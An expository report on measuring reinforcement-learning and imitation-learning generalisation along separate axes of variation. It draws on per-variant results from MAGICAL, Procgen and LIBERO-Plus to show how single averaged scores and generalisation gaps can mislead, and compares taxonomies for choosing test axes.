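# Measuring generalisation along separate axes of variation in reinforcement learning environments

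## Policies, environments and the generalisation gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, such as how to steer a character through a video game, balance a pole on a moving cart or push blocks around with a robot. Generalisation means doing well in situations that differ from those in training, such as a new game level, a heavier load or a table with the blocks in other places. Researchers usually measure it with one number, the average score on situations they held back from training. Measuring it along separate axes means changing one property at a time, such as colour or position, and recording a score for each change.

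### Policies, episodes and scores

At each step in an environment, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as closing a gripper. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network, and it often outputs a probability for each possible action.

An episode is one run from a starting situation until the agent finishes the task, fails, or reaches a fixed number of steps (the horizon). At steps along the way, the environment gives rewards, which are numbers the designer chose to mark progress. The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode. Some designers also apply a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When a task has a clear finish, the success rate (the share of episodes in which the policy completed the task) is easier to interpret than the return.

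An agent can learn a policy from rewards or from demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards those that led to higher returns. Imitation learning instead uses recordings of someone else, usually a human, doing the task. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, splits the recordings into pairs of an observation and the action the demonstrator took, then adjusts the policy until it gives those actions a high probability. Training uses no reward, but the experimenter still needs a score to test the policy. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) presents a suite of block-moving tasks and scores each whole episode from 0, for a policy that does nothing, to 1, for a perfect demonstrator.

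A policy trained on reward has practised in its training situations and experienced the consequences of its own mistakes, whereas a cloned policy has only the demonstrators' data. In MAGICAL, every demonstration of a task starts from the same arrangement of objects. Many of the best-known suites for measuring generalisation by factor test cloned policies, so their findings may not hold for policies trained on reward.

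### Contexts

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy often does not receive the full state. For example, a camera image shows where a block is but not how much friction it will meet.

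A single Markov decision process describes one game level, or one table with one set of blocks. Studying generalisation requires a collection of them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) represents this collection as a contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context *c* that specifies one instance of the environment. The starting states, physics, reward and observations may depend on *c*, but the set of actions is the same for every context. The context stays fixed during an episode but can change between episodes.

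A context can be a single number. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the length of a pendulum in one environment and the torso mass of a four-legged robot in another. They also compared agents that received this number with agents that inferred it from experience and agents that did neither. An evaluation should state whether the agent is given the context, since a robot with a load sensor faces an easier problem than one without.

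Contexts come up with certain probabilities, given by a distribution *p(c)*. The expected return of a policy π over a set of contexts *C* is then the average of its returns in the single contexts, each weighted by how often that context occurs:

$$R(\pi, C) = \sum_{c \in C} p_C(c)\, R(\pi, c)$$

Here $R(\pi, c)$ is the policy's expected return in context *c*, and $p_C$ is the distribution *p* rescaled so that the probabilities within *C* add up to one. For a continuous quantity such as friction, an integral replaces the sum. The result depends on the weights as well as the set, so the same policy on the same contexts gets a higher figure if the easy ones come up more often.

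The experimenter chooses two context sets, $C_{train}$ for training and $C_{test}$ for testing. In the zero-shot setting, which Kirk and colleagues survey, the policy gets no further training and no data from the test contexts before evaluation. Some researchers split $C_{test}$ further. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) has one test set inside the training range (interpolation) and another outside it (extrapolation), and no instance appears in more than one set.

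### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between the two expected returns:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{train}) - R(\pi, C_{test})$$

A policy that succeeds in 80% of training episodes and 55% of test episodes has a gap of 25 percentage points. A policy can have a gap of zero without generalising perfectly. As Kirk and colleagues point out, a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly everywhere. The test contexts may also happen to be easier than the training ones, which can offset a real loss in performance and bring the gap to zero.

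Measurements by Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, put numbers on this. He trained agents by reward on 200 levels of several simple video games, tested them on 100 others, and ran a policy that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels. For the trained agents he used two rules: "greedy", where the agent always takes the policy's most probable action, and "sampled", where it draws an action according to the policy's probabilities. Two of the games, coinrun and heist, gave these average returns:

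| Game and policy | Training levels | Test levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun, random actions | 2.94 | 3.28 | −0.34 |
| Coinrun, trained, greedy | 3.76 | 3.57 | 0.19 |
| Coinrun, trained, sampled | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 |
| Heist, random actions | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| Heist, trained for 8 million steps, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Heist, trained for 25 million steps, sampled | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

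Both trained rows for coinrun have a gap close to zero. The greedy agent's returns are statistically indistinguishable from random play, so it has no measurable advantage that could shrink on new levels. The sampled agent uses the same networks but is clearly above random on both sets of levels, so its small gap does mean that what it learned carried over.

Heist goes wrong in the other direction. A completed level pays 10 and anything else pays 0, so the returns convert directly into success rates. Between the shorter and the longer training, success on the training levels rose from 44% to 69%, while on the test levels it stayed at 29% to 30%, about where random play sits (32%). The gap more than doubled although the policy got no worse at anything. (The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so training length is not the only difference between the two rows.)

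This is a preprint by a single researcher, with agents trained on a small budget, and better-trained agents would presumably score clearly above the random floor in more of the games. The arithmetic of the gap would still be the same. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) had already noted in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that some of their gaps were small only because training and test performance were both poor. A gap reported without the training and test returns is therefore close to uninterpretable. Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap only as a supplement to test performance, for instance to choose between two algorithms with similar test scores. Keshari adds that the random floor should be reported next to both returns, along with the rule for picking actions.

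### Splitting a context into factors

So far the context has been a single label. It becomes useful for diagnosis once it has parts. Take a scene modelled on MAGICAL: a small robot with a gripper drives around a flat workspace with several coloured blocks on it, and its task is to push every red block into a marked region. Five things describe an instance of this scene:

$$c = (\text{positions},\ \text{shapes},\ \text{colours},\ \text{count},\ \text{friction})$$

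Each component is a factor, or axis of variation. A block can start anywhere in the workspace. Its shape is a square, a pentagon, a star or a circle, and its colour is red, green, blue or yellow. The number of blocks is a whole number. Friction is continuous, and the robot's camera cannot detect it. In MAGICAL, it is one of the hidden physical settings that the environment resamples at the start of each episode. Even a scene with three blocks has many contexts, since shape and colour alone allow (4 × 4)³ = 4,096 combinations.

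"Position" here means a block's starting position, which remains part of the context after the robot pushes the block. The block's current location is part of the changing state.

The factors change different parts of the decision process. Positions and count change the starting state. Colour changes the image and, in this task, also determines which blocks earn a reward. Friction changes the physics but not the image. Shape changes both, since a star looks different from a square and behaves differently in the gripper. Because these changes test different parts of what a policy has learned, it may cope with one but not another.

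Writing the context as five components allows an experimenter to hold four at their training values, vary the fifth, and compute the generalisation gap for that axis alone. This works only if the environment lets the experimenter set the components.

### Controllable and seed-based environments

Kirk and colleagues' survey divides environments by whether the experimenter can set the factors of variation directly. Controllable environments allow this. *CausalWorld* (2020), for example, simulates a robot that manipulates blocks and accepts commands of the form `do(floor_color='white', block_size=0.065)`. In a seed-based environment, the experimenter supplies only a random seed, and a program generates the whole instance from it. The survey calls this procedural content generation, and 21 of the 55 environments it listed used it at least in part.

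Procgen, built by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, is the best-known seed-based suite. It has 16 video-game-like environments, including coinrun and heist, each with a practically endless supply of levels. The level's seed is the context. Under the standard protocol for the easy setting, an agent trains by reward on a fixed set of 200 levels for 25 million steps, and its test score is the average over the full distribution of levels. The hard setting uses 500 training levels and 200 million steps. The protocol remains in use; *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, describes training on the first 200 levels of each game and testing on an unlimited stream that starts at level 200. Details vary between users, and Keshari's 100 test levels start at number 1,000.

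The protocol is a good test of whether an agent has learned the game or memorised its training levels, but it cannot give a separate result for each factor. The generator uses the seed to make every random choice in a level: the layout, the artwork, the positions of objects and enemies, and when they appear. Changing the seed from 17 to 18 resamples all of these together. If a policy completes level 17 and fails on level 18, any of the differences may be responsible. Averaging over thousands of levels does not separate the factors' effects, because the factors vary together in every level.

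The experimenter can still choose the number of training levels. In the 2019 experiments, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. This shows how much variety an agent needs in total, but not which kind of variety it lacked.

There are partial ways round this. The documentation for EnvPool, a software library that runs Procgen's games, lists a few visual switches that remove the backgrounds, restrict a game to one artistic theme or replace the artwork with plain shapes. These switches are coarse, and none of them changes where objects are or how many there are. An experimenter could also label generated levels, say by number of enemies, and compare the groups. But levels with more enemies may also be longer or more cramped, so the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the number of enemies. Kirk and colleagues judge measurement along specific factors in such environments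 to be "impossible without significant effort", which means either labelling levels in this way or taking the generator apart.

Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, rewrote Procgen's source code to expose more than 200 parameters across the 16 games, such as the number of sections in a map, the agent's speed or the starting size of a fish. The changes add about 10% to the computing time per step. Their examples also show that the original controls fix little, since two levels in the same easy mode can differ greatly in difficulty and some easy levels are harder than some hard ones. Kirk and colleagues recommend that new environments combine the two approaches, using a generator for variety and adjustable settings for the factors under study. However, C-Procgen lacks a standard evaluation protocol, which Tan and colleagues list as a limitation, so two groups that choose different parameters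 and ranges will get results that cannot be compared.

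## What a single score hides

Scoring a policy on one change at a time takes more work than averaging over a mixed test set, and it is harder to rank policies by a list of scores than by a single number. This is worthwhile only if the average would have misled someone. MAGICAL, the suite behind the block-pushing scene above, is a good test case because its results are available for each kind of change and each task.

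### How MAGICAL separates the changes

MAGICAL has eight tasks, which share a workspace and a robot. MoveToRegion has no blocks, and the robot only has to drive into a coloured rectangle (the goal region) and stay there. The other seven involve pushing blocks. In MoveToCorner the robot pushes one block to the opposite corner. In MatchRegions it collects every block of the goal region's colour, and in MakeLine it arranges all the blocks in a line. FindDupe starts with one block inside the goal region, and the robot must find a copy of it and push that in too. In FixColour several regions hold one block each, and the robot must remove the block whose colour doesn't match its region. In ClusterColour and ClusterShape the robot sorts blocks by colour and by shape.

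Besides the fixed arrangement used for the demonstrations (the demonstration condition), each task has up to seven test variants:

| Variant | What differs from the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Jitter | The robot and objects shift or turn by up to 5% of the possible range |
| Layout | The robot, blocks and goal regions start in random places, and the regions change size |
| Colour | Random colours, within the rules of the task |
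| Shape | Random block shapes, within the rules of the task |
| CountPlus | The number of blocks, along with their positions, colours and shapes |
| Dynamics | Slightly different friction and motor strength |
| All | Every change the task allows, at once |

Some combinations of task and variant make no sense. MoveToRegion has no blocks, so Shape and CountPlus do not apply. MoveToCorner has no Layout variant because changing the block's starting point would make the goal ambiguous. The demonstrations show a block going from the bottom right corner to the top left, so the goal could be either the top left corner or the side opposite the starting point.

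### The pooled scores

Toyer and colleagues mainly tested two algorithms, behavioural cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, which is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. Like cloning, GAIL learns from demonstrations instead of a designer's reward, but its policy also practises in the environment, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, though only in the demonstration condition.

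The team recorded 25 demonstrations for each task, and each training run used 10 of them, drawn at random. They trained each algorithm five times per task and ran every policy for 100 episodes on each variant. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the tasks. The CountPlus and Dynamics columns are averages of the published per-task scores.

| Algorithm | Demonstration | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape | CountPlus | Dynamics |
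|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.70 |

GAIL scores lower than behavioural cloning on new colours, both overall and in six of the eight tasks. Anyone choosing by the average over the six test variants in the table would still pick GAIL, which averages 0.43 against 0.38 for cloning.

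An average score of 0.43 doesn't show which changes a policy can handle or how it fails. Relative to their demonstration scores, both algorithms handle small shifts, new shapes and altered friction fairly well, but their scores collapse when the objects are moved. Toyer and colleagues observed that in FixColour the robot drove much the same forward arc wherever it started, which suggests that it had memorised a movement. The robot often froze or set off in the wrong direction when blocks had unfamiliar colours, but unfamiliar shapes rarely gave it trouble.

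Even these columns are averages, and they don't all cover the same tasks. The Layout column leaves out MoveToCorner, one of the easiest tasks (GAIL scores 0.99 on its demonstration condition). GAIL's average demonstration score is 0.72 across all tasks, but 0.69 across the seven that have a Layout variant. The difference is small here, but it could be large in a suite where the easy tasks support only some of the changes.

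An average can also be far from every score behind it. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (2022) used MAGICAL again and reported an average beside the scores for each variant. For GAIL on MatchRegions, the average is 0.46, which includes the demonstration condition. GAIL scored 0.81 on the demonstration condition, 0.79 on Jitter, 0.77 on Dynamics, 0.76 on Shape, 0.24 on Colour, 0.17 on Layout, 0.09 on All and 0.08 on CountPlus. No score lies between 0.24 and 0.76, so the average would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the policy succeeds about half the time in a changed scene.

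### Two policies with nearly the same average

The clearest example in MAGICAL comes from a comparison of camera views. In the robot-centred view, the picture moves with the robot, so the robot always appears at the same spot and facing the same way. In the fixed view, the picture always shows the whole workspace and the robot moves around within it. Toyer and colleagues trained GAIL with each view. On MoveToRegion an episode scores 1 if the robot ends up inside the goal region and 0 otherwise, so these scores are success rates:

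| Variant | Robot-centred view | Fixed view |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jitter | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Layout | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Colour | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Dynamics | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of the four single changes | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Both policies are perfect in the demonstration condition, and their averages differ by less than 0.03. But one usually finds the region when it has moved and fails more than half the time when the region changes colour, while the other is barely affected by the colour change and almost always fails when the region moves. The success rates differ by 0.63 on Layout and 0.55 on Colour. These differences are far too large to be chance, since the largest standard deviation between training runs in those four results is 0.09.

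The robot's behaviour explains the Layout scores. With the robot-centred view, the policy tended to turn until the goal region was in the middle of the picture and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. With the fixed view, the robot often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner. The explanation for the Colour scores is a guess. The region stays where it was in the demonstrations, so a policy that has learned where to drive, without relying much on what is there, can do very well on Colour but fail when the region moves. If that happened here, the same weakness partly explains both the 0.95 on Colour and the 0.08 on Layout.

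Prose summaries can lose the same information as averages. Toyer and colleagues conclude that the fixed view brought no improvement on most tasks. This is fair for the other changes, but with GAIL the fixed view raised the Colour score in five of the eight tasks and the pooled Colour score from 0.27 to 0.39.

### The average as a weighted sum

Every average over axes contains a decision about how much each axis matters. Write $s_i(\pi)$ for the score of policy π on axis *i*, and $w_i$ for the weight of that axis. The overall score is

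$$S(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(\pi), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

and the difference between two policies A and B is

$$S(A) - S(B) = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl(s_i(A) - s_i(B)\bigr)$$

Axes on which the two policies score the same drop out of the comparison. In the MoveToRegion example, Dynamics drops out completely and Jitter nearly does, so the ranking comes down to Layout and Colour. Give Layout the weight *w* and Colour the rest, 1 − *w*. Then

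$$S_{\text{robot-centred}} = 0.71w + 0.40(1-w) = 0.40 + 0.31w$$

$$S_{\text{fixed}} = 0.08w + 0.95(1-w) = 0.95 - 0.87w$$

The two views score equally when 1.18*w* = 0.55, or *w* ≈ 0.47. The fixed view scores higher below that weight and the robot-centred view above it. A plain average weights Layout and Colour equally (*w* = 0.5), so it favours the robot-centred view because 0.5 happens to be just above 0.47.

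That weight follows from the number of variants the designers defined, not from a deliberate choice. Suppose they had split Colour into two variants, hue and brightness, and each policy had scored the same on both as it now does on Colour. The plain average over the five variants would then be 0.70 for the robot-centred view and 0.79 for the fixed view, which would reverse the ranking without any change to the policies.

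If one policy is at least as good as another on every axis, and better on some, no set of weights can rank it lower. Toyer and colleagues found this when they repeated the camera comparison on MoveToRegion with behavioural cloning. The robot-centred view scored higher on Jitter (0.88 against 0.57), Layout (0.48 against 0.09), Colour (0.60 against 0.56) and Dynamics (0.88 against 0.61). The Colour difference is well within the variation between runs, but any reasonable average correctly ranks the robot-centred view higher. A reader who sees only the two averages cannot tell whether different weights would change the ranking.

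### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS accepted the MAGICAL paper, by Toyer and colleagues, in 2020 and published the reviews. Some of the reviewers' objections apply to measurement by axis in general. One reviewer was not surprised that the two algorithms failed, since both assume that testing happens under the training conditions. The reviewer wanted the paper to separate ordinary imitation learning from "robust" imitation learning, which has to work when conditions change. Toyer and colleagues agreed and adopted the term.

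The same reviewer complained of a "huge level of noise" in the results. In the pooled table, GAIL's Layout score is 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.23. The reply was that most of this spread comes from pooling easy and hard tasks, and the per-task results support this. On MatchRegions, for instance, GAIL scores 0.21 on Layout with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. Some tasks are noisy even on their own, such as MakeLine, where GAIL's demonstration score is 0.33 ± 0.19.

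The reviewer's harder objection was that a new benchmark should put algorithms in a sensible order, or in "some multi-dimensional generalization of an ordering". Toyer and colleagues responded by adding two more algorithms, neither of which generalised better than GAIL. They also argued that nobody could know the right order in advance, because most imitation methods do not try to generalise this far. The reviewer raised the score to 6 but still gave the ordering objection as the main reason for not going higher.

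The objection is partly right, because per-axis scores rank one policy above another only when the first is at least as good on every axis. In the pooled results, GAIL scores higher than WGAIL-GP, a variant among the added algorithms, on every change in the paper's summary table. GAIL and behavioural cloning cannot be ranked this way, because cloning is better on colour but not on every change. This will not satisfy someone who wants a single ranking, but it describes the two algorithms accurately, and a single ranking would depend on weights that nobody has justified.

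Another reviewer found the tasks very artificial and doubted that a method which did well on them would help a household robot. This reviewer also thought the tasks should be too hard for existing methods, and would have preferred an add-on for existing benchmarks to a new one. Toyer and colleagues replied that only the demonstration conditions were easy, and that existing methods failed many of the test variants. They also said that most tasks in older benchmarks amount to running in one direction, which leaves few things to vary. The reviewer raised their score to 7, and according to the meta-review, the reply dealt with some of the major concerns. It did not address whether results on coloured blocks carry over to realistic robots.

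### The same problem in recent robot suites

More realistic tests now exist, and they show the same pattern. LIBERO-Plus is a suite of 10,030 simulated robot-arm tasks, each of which changes one of seven factors. Its users usually report a total score and a score for each factor. Many of the policies they test are vision-language-action models, which build on a pretrained vision-language model and turn images and an instruction into actions.

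*ΔWAM* (2026) presents a policy that learns from demonstrations and learns to predict how the scene will change. The paper reports a total of 87.8% for this policy, the best in its comparison and 2.1 points above the runner-up, the vision-language-action model π0.5. Under camera changes, however, the policy succeeds in 60.9% of cases, 14.9 points behind the best competitor. The table compares it with π0.5 and Fast-WAM, the earlier policy whose design it follows. The last row weights the scores above it by the numbers of test cases, which come from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

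| Factor | Test cases | ΔWAM | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 60.9 | 75.4 | 16.4 |
| Robot starting pose | 1,550 | 96.2 | 77.5 | 44.5 |
| Instruction wording | 1,537 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 86.8 | 96.9 | 78.2 |
| Background | 1,076 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 53.7 |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 96.4 | 89.7 | 37.7 |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 58.4 | 85.7 | 60.7 |
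| Reported total | 10,030 | 87.8 | 85.7 | 51.5 |
| Total recomputed from the rows above | 10,030 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 50.0 |

ΔWAM is even weaker on layout than on camera, scoring 27.3 points below π0.5 and slightly below Fast-WAM, although its reported total is 36.3 points higher than Fast-WAM's. A team that looked only at the total would miss that the policy had got no better at finding objects in new places.

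The total in the last row doesn't match the factor scores. *ΔWAM* defines its total as all successes divided by all test cases, so the published factor scores can be used to check it. With the suite's own counts, they give 82.8%, not 87.8%, a difference of about 500 successful episodes. A plain mean of the seven scores gives 83.4%, so a different averaging rule doesn't explain the gap either. The evaluation may have used a different mix of test cases, or one of the published figures may be wrong. π0.5 comes first on the recomputed figures, so the claim to the best total is uncertain.

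Other papers report similar problems. *REKI* (2026) recomputed the LIBERO-Plus totals of two other policies because the published totals did not match the factor scores. *GenPA* (2026) traced the sources of the totals in its comparison and found several methods of averaging. One total was a mean over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, another was an approximate reconstruction, and for two more the weighting was unclear. It also lists a policy called Qwen-RobotManip at 89.0%, a total that does agree with the policy's factor scores and is higher than ΔWAM's reported figure.

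*Leap-VLA* (2026) provides the closest recent equivalent of the MoveToRegion example. This vision-language-action model scores 69.2% in total on LIBERO-Plus. OpenVLA-OFT, another such model, scores 69.6% in the results of Fei and colleagues, which puts the two side by side on a leaderboard.

| Factor | Leap-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 77.2 | 56.4 |
| Robot starting pose | 68.4 | 31.9 |
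| Image noise | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| Lighting | 53.5 | 88.7 |
| Background | 55.6 | 93.3 |
| Total over all seven factors | 69.2 | 69.6 |

*Leap-VLA* attributes its profile to a policy that relies on geometry and motion but has overfitted to the light and colours of its training images. The policy looks like the better choice for a windowless laboratory where people keep bumping the camera, while OpenVLA-OFT looks better for a robot beside a window with the camera bolted down. The 0.4-point difference between their total scores doesn't help with either decision.

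### When one number is enough

A single average is the right measure for someone who knows how often each condition will occur and cares only about the expected result. If the goal region in MoveToRegion will move in 30% of episodes and change colour in the other 70%, expected success is 0.49 with the robot-centred view and 0.69 with the fixed view. The fixed view is then the better choice, and knowing where each policy fails would not change that.

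Such a tester doesn't need separate axes and can instead draw test contexts from the conditions of use and average the results. This average estimates the expected return $R(\pi, C)$, weighted to match those conditions. It also covers cases where several things change together, which tests of single changes leave out, and it needs fewer episodes for the same precision. With 700 episodes, one overall success rate has a standard error of at most 1.9 percentage points, whereas 100 episodes on each of seven axes give a standard error of up to 5 points per axis.

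The argument depends on knowing the mix of variations a robot will face, and benchmark totals rarely reflect anyone's mix. In LIBERO-Plus, the weights come from how the suite was built. Fei and colleagues generated 2,000 candidate tasks for each factor, removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve, and balanced what remained. This left 1,076 background tasks and 1,601 image noise tasks. Noise therefore counts for about 1.5 times as much as background, partly because the 2025 models did better on background tasks. The weights don't account for how often a real robot meets a blurred image or a new tablecloth.

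The expected result may also be the wrong measure. If a buyer insists on at least 50% success under every kind of change, neither MoveToRegion policy qualifies, whatever the weights. A developer deciding what data to collect next needs to know whether the policy fails on layout or on colour.

Publishing the score and number of test cases for each axis serves readers who want an overall average as well as those who need the separate scores, which can't be recovered from the average. *RoboSeed* (2026) does this for a policy with a LIBERO-Plus total of 80.03%. The policy's success rate ranges from 94.92% under new lighting to 65.67% under new camera viewpoints and 60.77% with new starting poses of the robot. A laboratory that expects only camera and starting-pose changes, in roughly the suite's proportions, can add the published counts for those two factors to get 1,992 successes in 3,149 attempts,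 or 63%. That estimate holds only if the laboratory's changes are about as severe as the suite's, and *RoboSeed* warns that the categories differ in difficulty. It also assumes one change at a time. If the camera and starting pose both change in the same attempt, the success rate can't be calculated by weighting the two separate scores.

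## Choosing the axes of variation

Per-axis scores cover only the axes a designer chose, and designers choose different ones. MAGICAL has six test variants plus one that changes everything, LIBERO-Plus has seven factors, and a recent taxonomy for robot arms has 22 axes. A designer can choose axes by asking which part of the environment changes, what the policy must handle, or where in the physical scene the change comes from.

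### Three ways to draw up a list

Kirk and colleagues sort variation by the part of the decision process that changes: the initial state, the dynamics (the physics), the observation or the reward. This scheme suits someone building or modifying a simulator, since the code for each part is usually separate. It also works for any reinforcement learning environment, including those without a camera or an instruction.

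*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, by Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), starts from the policy instead. Their taxonomy, ★-Gen, is for robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction, and the policies they tested all learned from demonstrations. A base task τ consists of a distribution of starting states, an instruction $l_\tau$ and a rule for success. A perturbation turns it into a new task τ′, and three tests classify the change:

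- It is visual if the distribution of the first camera image changes: $p_\tau(o_0) \neq p_{\tau'}(o_0)$.
- It is semantic if the instruction changes: $l_\tau \neq l_{\tau'}$.
- It is behavioural if an expert policy would choose its actions differently.

A change can meet one, two or all three conditions, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 categories. Gao and colleagues filled them with 22 axes:

| Category | Axes | Example |
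|---|---|---|
| Visual | 4 | The camera moves |
| Semantic | 5 | The instruction calls the carrot "the orange object" |
| Behavioural | 2 | The object is heavier but looks the same |
| Visual + behavioural | 5 | The object starts somewhere else |
| Semantic + behavioural | 4 | The carrot goes in the sink instead of on the plate |
| Visual + semantic | 1 | The purple cup is now blue, and the instruction says so |
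| All three | 1 | A zucchini replaces the carrot |

The visual test uses only the first image, so a slippery table counts as purely behavioural even though later images will differ once the block starts to slide. The number of categories depends on the policy's inputs. Without an instruction there are three categories, and adding a touch sensor to the original three channels would make 15.

★-Gen groups variation into three levels, one more than most lists of axes. Dimming a lamp is a perturbation, all changes of lighting form a factor, and lighting, blur and contrast together form an axis called Image Augmentations. Kirk and colleagues use "factor" and "axis" more or less interchangeably, so a reader comparing two suites should check which level each one reports.

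*Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) groups factors of variation by their physical source. Its framework, F-ACIL, is designed for deciding which demonstrations to collect, but the factors could equally serve as test axes. The object factors are texture (transparent, mirror-like, diffuse or light-absorbing), geometry (cylindrical, dish-like, rod-like or irregular) and size. The environment factors are light intensity, colour temperature, shadow direction, surface material and clutter. The action factors are the object's starting position and orientation. Xiao and colleagues use these to describe the variety of movements because a robot can put a cup on a tray by many different paths.

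### The same factors in each scheme

The table shows where the five factors of the block-pushing scene fall in each scheme. Kirk and colleagues' survey does not classify these factors individually, so the second column is this report's own application of their four parts to the scene.

| Factor | Part of the decision process | ★-Gen | F-ACIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Initial state | Visual + behavioural | Action |
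| Shape | Observation and dynamics | Visual + behavioural | Object (geometry) |
| Colour | Observation, and reward where colour decides the target | Visual, semantic or both, depending on the instruction | None |
| Count | Initial state | No axis of its own | Only as clutter |
| Friction | Dynamics | Behavioural | None |

Changes in position are easy to classify in every taxonomy, but changes in colour are not. In ★-Gen, repainting a cup is a visual change if the instruction never mentioned its colour. If the instruction was "pick up the purple cup", the wording has to change too, so the change is both visual and semantic. Rewording "pick up the cup" to "pick up the blue cup" without changing the cup is purely semantic. F-ACIL's texture factor describes how a surface interacts with light, so a red mug and a blue mug can be identical in every object factor.

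★-Gen's list has no axis that fits a change of colours in the MatchRegions task, in which the robot collects the blocks that match the goal region's colour. New colours change both the image and which blocks the robot should push. The task has no instruction to reword, so the change belongs in ★-Gen's visual and behavioural category. The five axes in that category cover only object poses, interacting scene elements such as clutter, altered object geometry, new robot bodies and mirrored two-armed movements.

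Each scheme is useful for a different step. Going through the four parts of the decision process shows what an environment could vary. Examining the physical scene, as F-ACIL does, reveals factors that a programmer may not have thought of, such as shadow direction. ★-Gen's three tests then show what each candidate axis requires of the policy, which matters most when interpreting the score.

### Factors to ignore and factors to respond to

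For every axis, the tester has to ask whether correct behaviour should change when the factor does. If it should, the factor is task-relevant. If not, it is a nuisance factor. Toyer and colleagues designed MAGICAL's Colour variant to cover both cases, so it tests whether a policy responds to colour in some tasks and whether it ignores colour in others. Their results for behavioural cloning, grouped by what the task requires, are:

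| Task | Should colour affect what the robot does? | Demonstration | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | No | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MoveToRegion | No | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| MakeLine | No | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| ClusterShape | No | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| MatchRegions | Yes | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| FindDupe | Yes | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| FixColour | Yes | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| ClusterColour | Yes | 0.16 | 0.01 |

On average, the cloned policies lost 28% of their score where colour was a nuisance and 50% where it was task-relevant. The pooled Colour score of 0.39 combines these two losses. A robot with a black-and-white camera should do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, so a per-axis profile needs to list them separately.

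Failures on the two kinds of test also mean different things. A policy that stops reaching the goal region in MoveToRegion because the region is now green has reacted to something it should have ignored. In MatchRegions, a policy may fail because it still picks the old targets, or because unfamiliar colours disrupt it as they do in MoveToRegion. An experimenter who controls the environment can separate these explanations, because swapping red and blue on both the blocks and the region leaves the right blocks unchanged, while recolouring only the region changes which blocks are right. A policy that succeeds after the swap but fails when only the region is recoloured has probably failed to use colour to choose its targets.

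The effect of changing shapes also depends on whether shape matters to the task. In the five tasks where shape should not affect the choice of block or its destination, cloning's average score fell from 0.60 to 0.57 when the shapes changed. In ClusterShape, where the robot has to sort by shape, it fell from 0.35 to 0.01. The earlier finding that unfamiliar shapes rarely caused trouble therefore applies mostly to tasks where shape is irrelevant. Shape also matters in FindDupe, but the score there fell only from 0.89 to 0.80, possibly because the colours stay as they were in the demonstrations, so colour alone often still identifies the right block. Changing a task-relevant factor therefore doesn't test whether a policy responds to that factor unless the change also alters the right answer.

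A policy may have to ignore a change in some respects but not others. A robot pushing a star instead of a square should choose the same target but may have to push it differently. This is why ★-Gen classes a new shape as behavioural, whereas Toyer and colleagues describe most of their tasks as ones where the policy should be invariant to shape. Both descriptions are right, because ★-Gen's concerns the movement and Toyer and colleagues' concerns the choice of target.

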